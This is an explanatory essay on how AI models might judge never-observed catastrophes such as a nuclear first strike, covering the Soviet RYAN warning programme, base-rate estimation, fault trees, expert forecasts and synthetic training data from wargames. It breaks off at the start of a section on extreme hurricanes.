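# Judging catastrophic events that have never happened: AI models trained without real examples

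## What it means to judge an event that has never happened

An unprecedented event is a defined kind of event that people think is possible but that has no recorded case. A nuclear first strike is the main example. An AI model meant to judge whether such an attack is likely, or already under way, can't be trained on past attacks, so its developers must use substitutes such as wargames, simulations, strategic theory and the history of other wars. Weather forecasters face a milder form of the problem when a storm exceeds every storm on record, but they find out within days whether the forecast was right. Judgments about a first strike have never been checked against a real one, and most of the work aims to prevent one from happening.

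The Soviet Union tried to build a warning system under these conditions. According to the CIA (1997), Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and began an intelligence collection programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990) later reconstructed how RYAN worked. The US government declassified part of the board's top-secret review, *The Soviet "War Scare"*, in 2015.

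### What went into RYAN and what came out

One half of the programme was a computer model that the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed in the 1970s and put into service in 1979. According to the Board, it held 40,000 weighted elements, which about 200 employees kept up to date. The state planning agency supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves. American analysts never saw the elements, but their sources reported that the KGB had chosen the military, political and economic factors it thought decisive in the Second World War. So the KGB based its model of how a nuclear attack comes about on a very different kind of war.

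The other half was people watching for signs of an attack. A catalogue that the KGB shared with its East German allies, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), lists signs ranging from the order to launch missiles to an unusual number of official cars in the White House car park and the arrival of former presidents in Washington. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of the East German files by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, reports that the list had 292 indicators by May 1986. The East Germans thought they could cover 226 of them, some better than others.

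The KGB used a computer to rate Soviet power on a scale that set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100. The programme's experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60, and safe by a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the figure was 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

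A ratio of power does not by itself give the probability of an attack. KGB analysts treated it as a measure of danger because they assumed that the United States might be inclined to strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. None of the 40,000 elements could test that assumption, since no nuclear power had struck another at any ratio. The closest thing to a test was the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States alone had the bomb and did not attack, which was evidence against the assumption.

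The human reporting had a different fault. From February 1983, Moscow required its stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The Board found that none of the political officers working on the task in London believed an attack was imminent, but they sent what they could find. One item was a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an indicator, and headquarters singled it out for praise. The London station also took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable. Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer and British agent who revealed the programme, called this a "vicious circle" in which alarm in Moscow produced more reports, which produced more alarm.

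The attack that Soviet leaders had expected for more than two years did not come. By early 1985 hardly anyone in the KGB took the threat seriously, though the monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, as Schaefer and colleagues show.

Sources disagree about how frightened the Kremlin was. The Board concluded that the fear was genuine, but conceded that it did not know how much the computer model influenced the leadership's thinking and had no evidence of military plans tied to the model. Miles is sceptical. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, he found that the alert of forces in East Germany and Poland, which others had treated as a reaction to the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, ended before the exercise began. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* contrasts this finding with the Board's account. The programme's design is better established than its effect. Soviet and East German documents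 confirm the indicators, but the evidence for the 100-point scale is weaker, because the Board qualifies it with "reportedly" and censors have blacked out much of the surrounding text.

### The event itself

A nuclear first strike is a nuclear attack meant to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent before it can fire, by destroying its nuclear weapons or the means of ordering their use. Marshal Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had this in mind when he wrote in September 1983 of a "disarming" blow against the USSR. He argued that the defender would always keep enough weapons to retaliate, but an attack meant to disarm the opponent is a first strike even if it fails. The definition also covers an attack by a country that believes it is only striking before its opponent does.

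The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were not strikes meant to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy. Japan had no nuclear weapons to destroy or to retaliate with, and the United States dropped the bombs to end a war it had been fighting for more than three and a half years. The bombings were the first use of nuclear weapons, but they provide almost no evidence about how a government behaves when its target can launch a nuclear attack in return.

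There have been two nuclear attacks in war but no first strikes, so the definition determines whether there are any real cases to count. If a designer labels the 1945 bombings "nuclear attack" in a training set, the model will learn that such attacks come late in a long conventional war, from a few aircraft, against a country with no nuclear weapons to fire back. Other nuclear events also need their own definitions. Firing a single battlefield weapon at advancing troops would be first use but not a first strike, and an accidental launch would lack a first strike's aim.

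### Probability, detection, recommendation

A model that judges first strikes might produce any of three outputs, and people slide easily from one to another.

An AI model might give a probability, such as a 2% chance of a first strike in the next twelve months. No single outcome can show that a 2% forecast was right or wrong. Testing it requires collecting many such forecasts and comparing them with what happened.

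A detection is a claim that an attack has already begun. Testing a detector requires some cases known to contain an attack and others known not to, so that the tester can count the misses and false alarms. The detector must also be fast. By the Board's figures, Soviet radars before the early 1980s gave about 13 minutes of warning of American land-based missiles, and new radars and satellites raised that to about 30, so a detector that took an hour would be useless even if it were perfectly accurate. Much of the KGB's catalogue falls between detecting an attack and estimating its probability. An order to launch is very nearly the event itself, whereas a full car park is at most a reason to raise the probability slightly, but the catalogue lists both under the same heading.

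A recommendation is a proposed action, such as putting bombers on alert, calling off an exercise or waiting. It depends on both the probability of the event and how bad each possible mistake would be, so two people who agree on the probability can reasonably disagree about the action. A 2% chance might justify telephoning the other side but not launching. To test a model's recommendations, researchers have to state in advance how bad each mistake would be, then see what the model chooses across many situations. They attempt this by putting language models in charge of simulated crises.

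The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board made the same separation when it criticised American intelligence estimates from 1984, which had declared flatly that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The Board wanted analysts to give each reading of the evidence two weights, one for how probable it was and one for the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. An analyst could then have thought the Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still have advised against provoking it. During Able Archer, the American officers in charge did nothing when parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. The Board thought this was correct but attributed it to "instinct, not informed guidance". Because this was only one good outcome, it is little evidence that the officers' way of deciding was sound.

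RYAN combined these questions in one figure. The figure measured relative power, but its users read it as the likelihood of an attack. The mark at 40 also tied it to the question of whether to act, since the Board describes the computer program as meant to warn when a preemptive Soviet attack might be justified. Such an attack would have been a nuclear first strike, so a false warning could have helped cause the event the system was meant to prevent.

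### The terms used in testing

A base rate is how often an event occurs, per year or per case examined, before anyone considers the evidence in the present case. People tend to neglect it, which leads to large errors when the event is rare. In an invented example, one fortnight in a thousand comes just before an attack, and the White House car park is unusually full in 90% of those fortnights and in 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 fortnights, 100 precede an attack, and the car park is full in 90 of them. It is also full in 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. So when the car park is full, the chance that an attack is coming is 90 in 5,085, or a little under 2%.

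Of the three numbers in this calculation, the KGB could have measured only the 5%, by counting cars in quiet years. Measuring the 90% and the one in a thousand would have required attacks to count. This problem came up in August 1984, when a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, met his East German counterparts. Wolf (1984), the East German intelligence chief, recorded in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* that Shapkin advised listing only indicators that were indispensable to a surprise attack. But Shapkin also warned that a real decision to attack would not necessarily set off every indicator on the list, because about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. A few indicators, above all the launch order, are logically indispensable, but only an attack could have shown whether the rest were.

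Ground truth is the real outcome used to score a judgement. For RYAN, the outcome every fortnight was no attack. That gives some information, but not enough to distinguish a good warning system from one that never warns. The Board noticed a similar temptation among American analysts, for whom "the safest prediction is always that tomorrow will be like today".

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

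A proper scoring rule marks probability forecasts in such a way that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she really believes. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. For a forecast of a 10% chance of rain:

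- it stays dry: (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
- it rains: (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

If a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 10%, her expected score for saying so is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Saying either 0% or 20% would give her an expected score of 0.10, so she does worse by moving her answer in either direction. But if the event never occurs, a forecaster who always said 0% would end with a perfect score of zero, whatever the real danger was.

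For a model trained without real examples, an actual first strike might well be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. Signals such as troop flights, cancelled holidays and busy radio networks may each look familiar, while their combination is new. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, makes this point about machine learning in general, arguing that little data on nuclear crises exists and that a system trained on other crises is more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one.

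### Two ways for a model to learn about first strikes

A designer can train a model on thousands of simulated crises, each labeled by whether it ended in a first strike, so that the model learns to tell them apart. Everything the model learns about first strikes then comes from the simulator's assumptions. This is a weakness, but critics can see the assumptions and change them. One of these assumptions is the base rate, the share of crises that end in a strike. If half the simulated crises do, to give the model enough examples, its raw probabilities will be far too high for the real world, where almost no crisis ends that way.

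A general language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has learned about nuclear war without anyone deliberately teaching it. Its training text includes strategy papers, Cold War histories, many novels and film scripts, and presumably accounts of RYAN, the Soviet programme to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. It is hard to tell which of these sources shaped a given answer, and how often nuclear missiles are launched in fiction is no guide to how often they would be launched in a real crisis.

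The oldest systems in use belong to neither type. Missile early warning has long relied on hand-written rules, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2024) explains. The rules identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, and human operators then check the result. Machine learning has mostly just been proposed for this job. Messmer thinks it could give leaders more time to decide, but also fears false alarms like those Soviet satellites produced in 1983. Militaries have turned to language models for other tasks. By 2024, branches of the US military were testing them for summarising documents and for wargaming, and China was reportedly using Baidu's Ernie Bot in combat simulations. SIPRI names no system trained on simulated first strikes, but it cautions that secrecy leaves very little public information about nuclear programmes.

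A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), argues that no government will let a machine make nuclear launch decisions, partly because no leader would give up so momentous a choice and partly because there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The commentary is persuasive that humans will keep control of launch decisions, but less reassuring about what they will believe when they make them. A system without launch authority can still inform leaders, as RYAN did through its monthly reports to the Politburo.

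Building such a model, or deciding whether to trust one, involves a series of tasks that depend on one another. The first is to estimate the event's base rate, or how likely it is, without past cases. This comes first because every later probability depends on it. The builder then generates artificial cases from wargames and simulations, and checks that the simulator resembles the world closely enough for the intended use. The next step is to test the model on known kinds of event withheld from its training and on the choices it makes in simulated crises, and to score the confidence it attaches to its answers. The builder sets the threshold for an alarm or a recommendation last, because it depends on the base rate, the errors found in testing, and how much worse one kind of mistake would be than the other.

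## Estimating the probability of an event with no past cases

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Dividing zero attacks by 81 years gives a base rate of zero. That estimate is useless because a warning system that starts from a probability of zero has to treat every alarm as false, however strong the evidence.

### What 81 quiet years can show

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer to this kind of problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance p of an attack, independently of other years, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the record is considered. For a given p, the probability of 81 quiet years is (1 − p)⁸¹, so each value of p is weighted in proportion to that expression, which favors small values. After n quiet years, the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2). For n = 81,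 that is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. This equals the fraction of years with an attack after adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an attack and one without.

Laplace's starting assumption is odd, since few people in 1945 would have thought a yearly chance near 90% as plausible as one near 1%. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys later proposed starting weights concentrated near 0 and near 1, chosen so that the result would not depend on whether one works with probabilities or another scale, such as odds. His version adds half an imaginary attack and half an imaginary quiet year to the record, which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%, roughly half of Laplace's figure from the same history.

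A third method uses no starting weights and puts an upper bound on the yearly chance, p. Solving (1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives p close to 3/81, or 3.7%, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper bound because, if the true chance were higher, 81 years without the event would occur less than 5% of the time. People often misread the bound as an estimate. It has no matching lower bound, because a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would have produced such a record 99% of the time.

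### What to count

All three figures depend on what counts as an event and what counts as a trial. The Forecasting Research Institute saw this in a 2022 tournament where 169 forecasters estimated catastrophic risks. Most who looked for a base rate for nuclear catastrophe chose zero. Others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event, and some excluded the Second World War as an outlier. One team noted that the choice could change the final estimate by a factor of ten or more.

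An estimate for a first strike excludes the 1945 bombings and the years before 1949, when there was no second nuclear power to disarm. That leaves 77 years, for which Laplace's rule gives an annual probability of 1.3% instead of 1.2%. Counting country-years instead of years changes the estimate more. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons have had them for about 500 country-years in total. Laplace's rule then gives 1/502 per country per year, or 1.8% a year for the nine combined.

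Counting crises gives yet another estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that only three crises since 1945 carried any real danger of nuclear attack. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of attack in the next such crisis. At three crises in 81 years, that averages only 0.7% a year, but anyone using a model during a crisis needs the 20% figure. That figure is based on just three cases, and by the reasoning behind the rule of three, even a 63% chance of attack per crisis would be compatible with no attack in any of them.

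The assumption of independent years fails for the same reason. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis held more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, though it made up 0.13% of the time. President Kennedy later put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Spread over 81 years, the lower figure gives 0.4% a year from that month alone. If risk is this concentrated, most of the quiet years provide little information, because war was unlikely in them anyway. An annual average also overstates the risk in nearly every week and greatly understates it in a few.

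### Whether survivors see a biased record

There is a stranger worry about the record, which is that only survivors can read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who estimate catastrophes from their own past will find too few, because a bad enough catastrophe would have left nobody to do the counting. They let P be the chance of a catastrophe in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Someone alive afterwards then finds a catastrophe in her past with probability

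PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and the paper concludes that the past gives no reassurance about events that would certainly have killed everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation takes P as known and works out what survivors will see, whereas real survivors know what they have seen and want to estimate P. Their long survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare, and this cancels the bias from seeing only histories with survivors.

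Suppose there have been 10 supervolcanic eruptions in 110 periods, and humanity survived them all, with a 1 in 10 chance each time. We want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 or 1/11. The probability of surviving all ten is 0.1¹⁰ under either hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare them. The rest is an ordinary coin-tossing problem. Ten eruptions in 110 periods favour 1/11 by more than a billion billion to one, so the observed frequency is the right guide here.

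An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, could make the survivor argument work only by adding assumptions, such as a very large number of inhabited planets. Thomas expects resistance to one of his own premises, that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist.

His reply looks right, but the dispute makes little difference to the estimate for nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear experts' median forecasts by 2100 were 8% for a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity and 0.55% for extinction. Very roughly, these forecasts imply that 93% of such catastrophes would leave survivors. Putting Q = 0.93 into the formula of Ćirković and colleagues raises Laplace's 1.2% to only 1.3%.

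### Building an estimate from parts

Engineers often have to judge machines that have never failed, and they learn more from the record by studying partial failures. Hellman's example is Concorde, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. That month, a tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. The first two events had therefore happened many times before the crash, and data from other aircraft could have supplied rough probabilities for the last two.

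A fault tree organises this kind of reasoning. The analyst puts the feared event at the top and works down through the conditions that could produce it, joining them with AND where all must hold and with OR where any one is enough. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities of conditions joined by AND and, when the probabilities are small, adds those of conditions joined by OR to get an approximate total.

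Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built such a tree for the United States and Russia. Their top event is a launch by a country that wrongly believes it is already under attack. That country strikes first but thinks it is retaliating, so it may not be trying to disarm its opponent. In the American procedure they describe, a signal from one sensor system leads to a "missile display conference". If a second system confirms the signal, a "threat assessment conference" follows. If confidence is high, officers call a "missile attack conference" and brief the president, who may have up to half an hour to decide, or almost no time if the apparent missile came from a nearby submarine.

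The tree has separate branches for calm periods and crises, and for ordinary false alarms and acts of nuclear terrorism that resemble an attack by the other side. For ordinary false alarms, Barrett and colleagues used public American data from 1977 to 1983. They gave each uncertain quantity a range and ran the tree many times with values drawn from those ranges. Their main case assumes that leaders could believe an alarm in calm times, while an alternative case treats this as essentially impossible. False-alarm data can't settle which assumption is right, because that depends on what a president would do.

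One branch of a tree like this, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. The chance of a US–Russian crisis in a given year is 2%. During a crisis there is a 10% chance of a serious false alarm, a 20% chance that officers promote the alarm to an attack conference, and a 10% chance that leaders then launch. Multiplying gives

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.00004,

or 1 in 25,000 a year.

That multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent once a crisis has begun, and they probably are not. A government that already expects an attack will accept weaker evidence at every stage. Suppose that in a fifth of crises the government is nervous in this way and in the rest it is calm:

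| Step, given a crisis | Calm government (80% of crises) | Nervous government (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarm | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Promotion to an attack conference | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Decision to launch | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 7.2% | 1.45% |

The average for each step is the same as before, but the chance of all three happening together is now 1.45% per crisis instead of 0.2%, and the yearly figure rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 3,400. Nearly all of the risk comes from the nervous fifth. An analyst who multiplied perfectly estimated averages would have underestimated the risk by a factor of seven. Barrett and colleagues include some of this dependence between steps by assuming that each country requires two kinds of sensor to agree in calm times but accepts one in a crisis. The RYAN programme would have moved the Soviet Union towards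 the nervous column because it increased its users' fear.

The individual numbers are often weak too, and some rest on samples of two people, which are too small to rely on heavily. During the Cuban crisis, by one account, the captain of a Soviet submarine ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman thinks around 25% would be a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would be used, given that one of the two officers wanted to use it. In another case he suggests 50% as a first rough estimate because one of two NATO generals was willing to risk a clash with Russian troops.

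Hellman estimates the annual risk of nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten, or even more coarsely. He reasonably rules out 10% a year as almost surely too high, since at that rate the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 5,000. He settles on around 1% a year, at which a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war. This is close to Laplace's figure, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both estimates rely on the same decades without a nuclear war.

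### How such estimates have fared

Early risk estimates for reactors and spacecraft can be tested against the accidents that followed. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used fault trees and related methods to put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Five reactors had suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The actual rate was therefore about 1 in 2,900 per reactor per year, roughly seven times the estimate.

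The comparison is a little unfair because Rasmussen's team studied American designs, and Chernobyl's was very different. The United States has had one such accident in more than 4,000 reactor-years. A true rate of 1 in 20,000 would produce at least one in that time with a probability of about a fifth, so the American record alone does not refute the estimate. The study also identified small leaks and operator errors as major dangers, and both played a part at Three Mile Island four years later. Its account of how accidents happen held up better than its margins of error for the total, which a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis had already found to be greatly understated in 1978.

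At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out power supplies across the site, including backups, and three reactor cores melted. Multiplying the failure rates of separate generators gives a tiny probability of losing them all. That calculation is valid only if the generators fail independently, and they don't when one wave can flood them together.

After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that there were no large statistical trials to consult before the *Challenger* launch. There had been 24 safe flights, though, and from those Laplace's rule gives a 1/26 chance, or about 4%, of losing the next one. That is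 two to three times the observed rate, but far closer to it than the managers' estimate. A 1995 fault-tree analysis for NASA gave about 1 in 130, roughly half the observed rate.

A careful tree can estimate a probability to within a factor of ten when its builders have data from thousands of component tests and from real flights or years of reactor operation. Analysts of nuclear war have neither kind of data. There is also reason to expect their estimates to be too low, because a tree gives zero probability to every path the analyst fails to imagine.

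### What experts say when asked for a number

The most thorough survey so far is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

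| Group | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Spread evenly over the period, a 5% chance is about 0.25% a year, and a 1% chance is about 0.05% a year. Both are far below the 1.2% from Laplace's rule, but that figure covers any nuclear use, however small. The rule gives a 19% chance of at least one use between the end of 2026 and the end of 2045, which would be consistent with the experts' 5% if about a quarter of uses led to 10 million deaths.

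The experts reached their figure differently. Their median was 1% for a deliberate nuclear detonation before 2030, other than a test, and 1.3% for an inadvertent one. Laplace's rule would have given about 7% for nuclear use over those years. Respondents with low forecasts cited deterrence and the rationality of leaders, which are reasons to think the future is safer than a count of past years without nuclear use suggests. They may be right, but much of the evidence that deterrence works comes from those same past years, so it would be easy to count that evidence twice.

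Estimates also depend on how and when the question is asked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 4% for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030. In the 2024 survey, another group of superforecasters gave 0.5% for any deliberate detonation before 2030 and 0.1% for an inadvertent one. The 2022 question described a narrower event, so its estimate should have been lower. Its longer period explains only a small part of the gap. A likelier reason is that forecasters in 2022 mentioned Russian nuclear use in Ukraine more than any other scenario.

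Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about six months. The experts know the subject, but they were mainly volunteers from a pool with very few people from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Waiting will not help much, since it would take many centuries without the event to tell which median is more accurate. Earlier panels do not have a clearly good record either. The 79 security experts surveyed for Senator Richard Lugar in 2005 gave a median probability of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, though that was still the more likely outcome at 20%.

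Asking about each step separately might narrow the disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study in which 36 experts did this for invented crises between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths and could escalate through five thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on a US state. The experts estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to the next and could add jumps that skipped thresholds.

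The answers varied enormously. For one Chinese scenario, estimates of the probability of an attack on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were replayed once a second, such an attack would happen after about eleven seconds by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Part of the reason is that multiplying the probabilities of several steps magnifies the differences at each step, so two people who sound much alike in discussion can reach very different results. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance ends at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step a 1% chance ends at 1 in 10 billion, which is 100,000 times lower.

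Individuals were also surprisingly confident about which path an attack would take. On average, they assigned 70% to 75% of the risk of an attack on a US state to a single path through the thresholds, yet for every scenario the group as a whole named at least five different paths as the most likely. Expertise made no difference to how high or low people's estimates were. These findings are a problem for training a model on experts' step-by-step probabilities, because the choice of expert would largely determine the result.

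### When the argument behind the number is wrong

A figure like 1 in 10 billion raises another problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of the event if the calculation is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

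Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of having a serious flaw. If it does have one, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

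A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is a low estimate for the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Their example of a flawed calculation in physics is the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

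Ord and colleagues also examine a safety analysis for an American particle collider, which put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, which is far larger than the estimated risk. Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom reported that the analysis had ignored the survivor effect. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated error. If Thomas is right about survivors, Tegmark and Bostrom were the ones who made the error. Either way, some capable people had made a mistake about a risk they had studied closely.

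According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist mentioned odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

The formula can be applied to the fault tree above. Say a complete tree puts inadvertent nuclear war at 1 in 25,000 a year, and there is a 10% chance that it leaves out an important path or a dependence between steps. If the tree is no good, the analyst has to fall back on the record, which suggests something like 1% a year:

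0.9 × 0.00004 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00104.

The answer is now about 1 in 1,000, and 97% of it comes from the second term. The 1% covers every route to nuclear use, not only false alarms, but cutting it to 0.1% still leaves a total more than three times the tree's own figure. A fault tree for nuclear war therefore can't push the estimate far below the one from a crude count of quiet years unless there are strong independent reasons to trust the tree.

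Doubt about a risk calculation could in principle lower the estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues accept. But when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. For an estimate near 1%, correcting for this doubt could move it either way and often makes little difference. Ord and colleagues also note that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments are wrong, which is why the Large Hadron Collider's safety case used several.

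The same reasoning applies to an AI model trained on simulated crises. If it outputs a one-in-a-million chance of attack, that probability is conditional on the simulator being right. Developers can correct the output for an unrealistic share of attacks in the training data, but this doesn't correct for other errors in the simulator.

### Where extreme value theory helps

Flood engineers also use extreme value theory to estimate the probability of events that nobody has recorded. The theory describes the largest values of a measured quantity, such as the highest tide of each year. If each year's maximum comes from many roughly independent observations, under fairly general conditions the maxima follow one family of curves, whatever the distribution of ordinary tides. An engineer can fit the curve's three parameters (its position, spread and tail thickness) to a century of yearly maxima and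 estimate the height that the sea should exceed once in a thousand years. After the North Sea flood of 1953, Dutch planners extrapolated from tide records in this way to set the height of their sea defences.

Estimating the probability of extreme events from ordinary ones works when the same process produces both, so that moderate floods carry information about huge ones. It can fail when the process changes. In the June 2021 heatwave in western Canada and the north-western United States, temperatures in some places exceeded the maximum possible under curves fitted to earlier summers.

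A nuclear first strike depends on a decision by a few people, and border incidents, missile tests and angry speeches don't automatically lead to one when they pass a certain level. Those people may decide against a strike in a severe crisis, or in favour of one in a mild crisis because they misread a signal. Statisticians therefore have no measured quantity whose extreme values are first strikes. They can fit the tail of the distribution of war deaths, but the wars before 1945 were fought without nuclear weapons, so their death tolls don't show how leaders behave when both sides have them.

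The theory could still help with one part of the problem. In Barrett and colleagues' tree, one route to disaster is a false alarm that lasts longer than the time leaders have to decide. The durations of false alarms can be measured, and their distribution has a tail. With enough records, an analyst could estimate how often an alarm would outlast a ten-minute deadline, even if none ever had. The analyst would still have to use judgement to estimate what leaders would do after the deadline passed.

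## Making training data from wargames and simulations

To adjust a probability from the base rate, a model has to learn which signs distinguish crises that end in a first strike from those that don't, so it needs examples of both. Many real crises have ended without a first strike, but developers have to create the examples that end in one. They must label each case they create, for example as "attack" or "no attack", and what the label means depends on how they created the case.

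### What the label records

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players make the decisions and either an umpire or a set of fixed rules determines the results. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes open-ended games, in which players can propose any move and an umpire rules on the outcome if later play depends on it. One game can therefore produce two kinds of label. If a player orders a nuclear strike and the umpire rules that half the enemy's missiles survived, "strike ordered" records the player's choice and "strike failed" records the umpire's opinion. A model meant to judge whether a government will attack needs labels of the first kind, which are useful only if players choose roughly as leaders would.

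Human games are also slow. A traditional game takes 12 to 18 months, according to *WarMatrix*, a 2026 U.S. Air Force briefing on a new wargaming system. Cohen (2026) writes in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that professional designers care more about how players reach decisions than about how the game ends. A dataset that labels only how each game ended would leave out most of what the designers wanted to learn.

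Sensor simulation gives much more reliable labels. Space Systems Command, which buys satellites for the US Space Force, uses a program called ASSET to make artificial satellite data "with known truths" for machine learning, including for missile-warning programmes. An operator specifies an object, and the program calculates what a sensor would record. The label is whatever the operator put in, so it is correct by construction, but only about physical facts. A missile's exhaust looks the same to an infrared sensor whether the launch is a test or the start of a war.

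An artificial recording can be wrong even when its label is right. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) used FLUX, an image generator designed mainly for ordinary visible-light pictures, to make 20,000 infrared scenes. Many came out too smooth because FLUX struggles to reproduce sensor noise, so the researchers added noise to a random subset. A physics-based simulator can calculate the noise from a description of the sensor, if its designers have included noise in the model.

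Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) has built SAGE, a system that can run wargames in which all the key players are AI, according to NextGen Defense. These games are cheap enough to repeat thousands of times. But when language models play every side, the training labels are also model output, so a model trained on them learns to predict what a language model writes when asked to play a president.

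### Turning an ordinary hurricane into an extreme one

Developers can also start from a real event and alter it until it becomes extreme, as Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did with hurricanes in *Gray Swan Factory*. They use "gray swan" to mean a plausible extreme event that nobody has observed.

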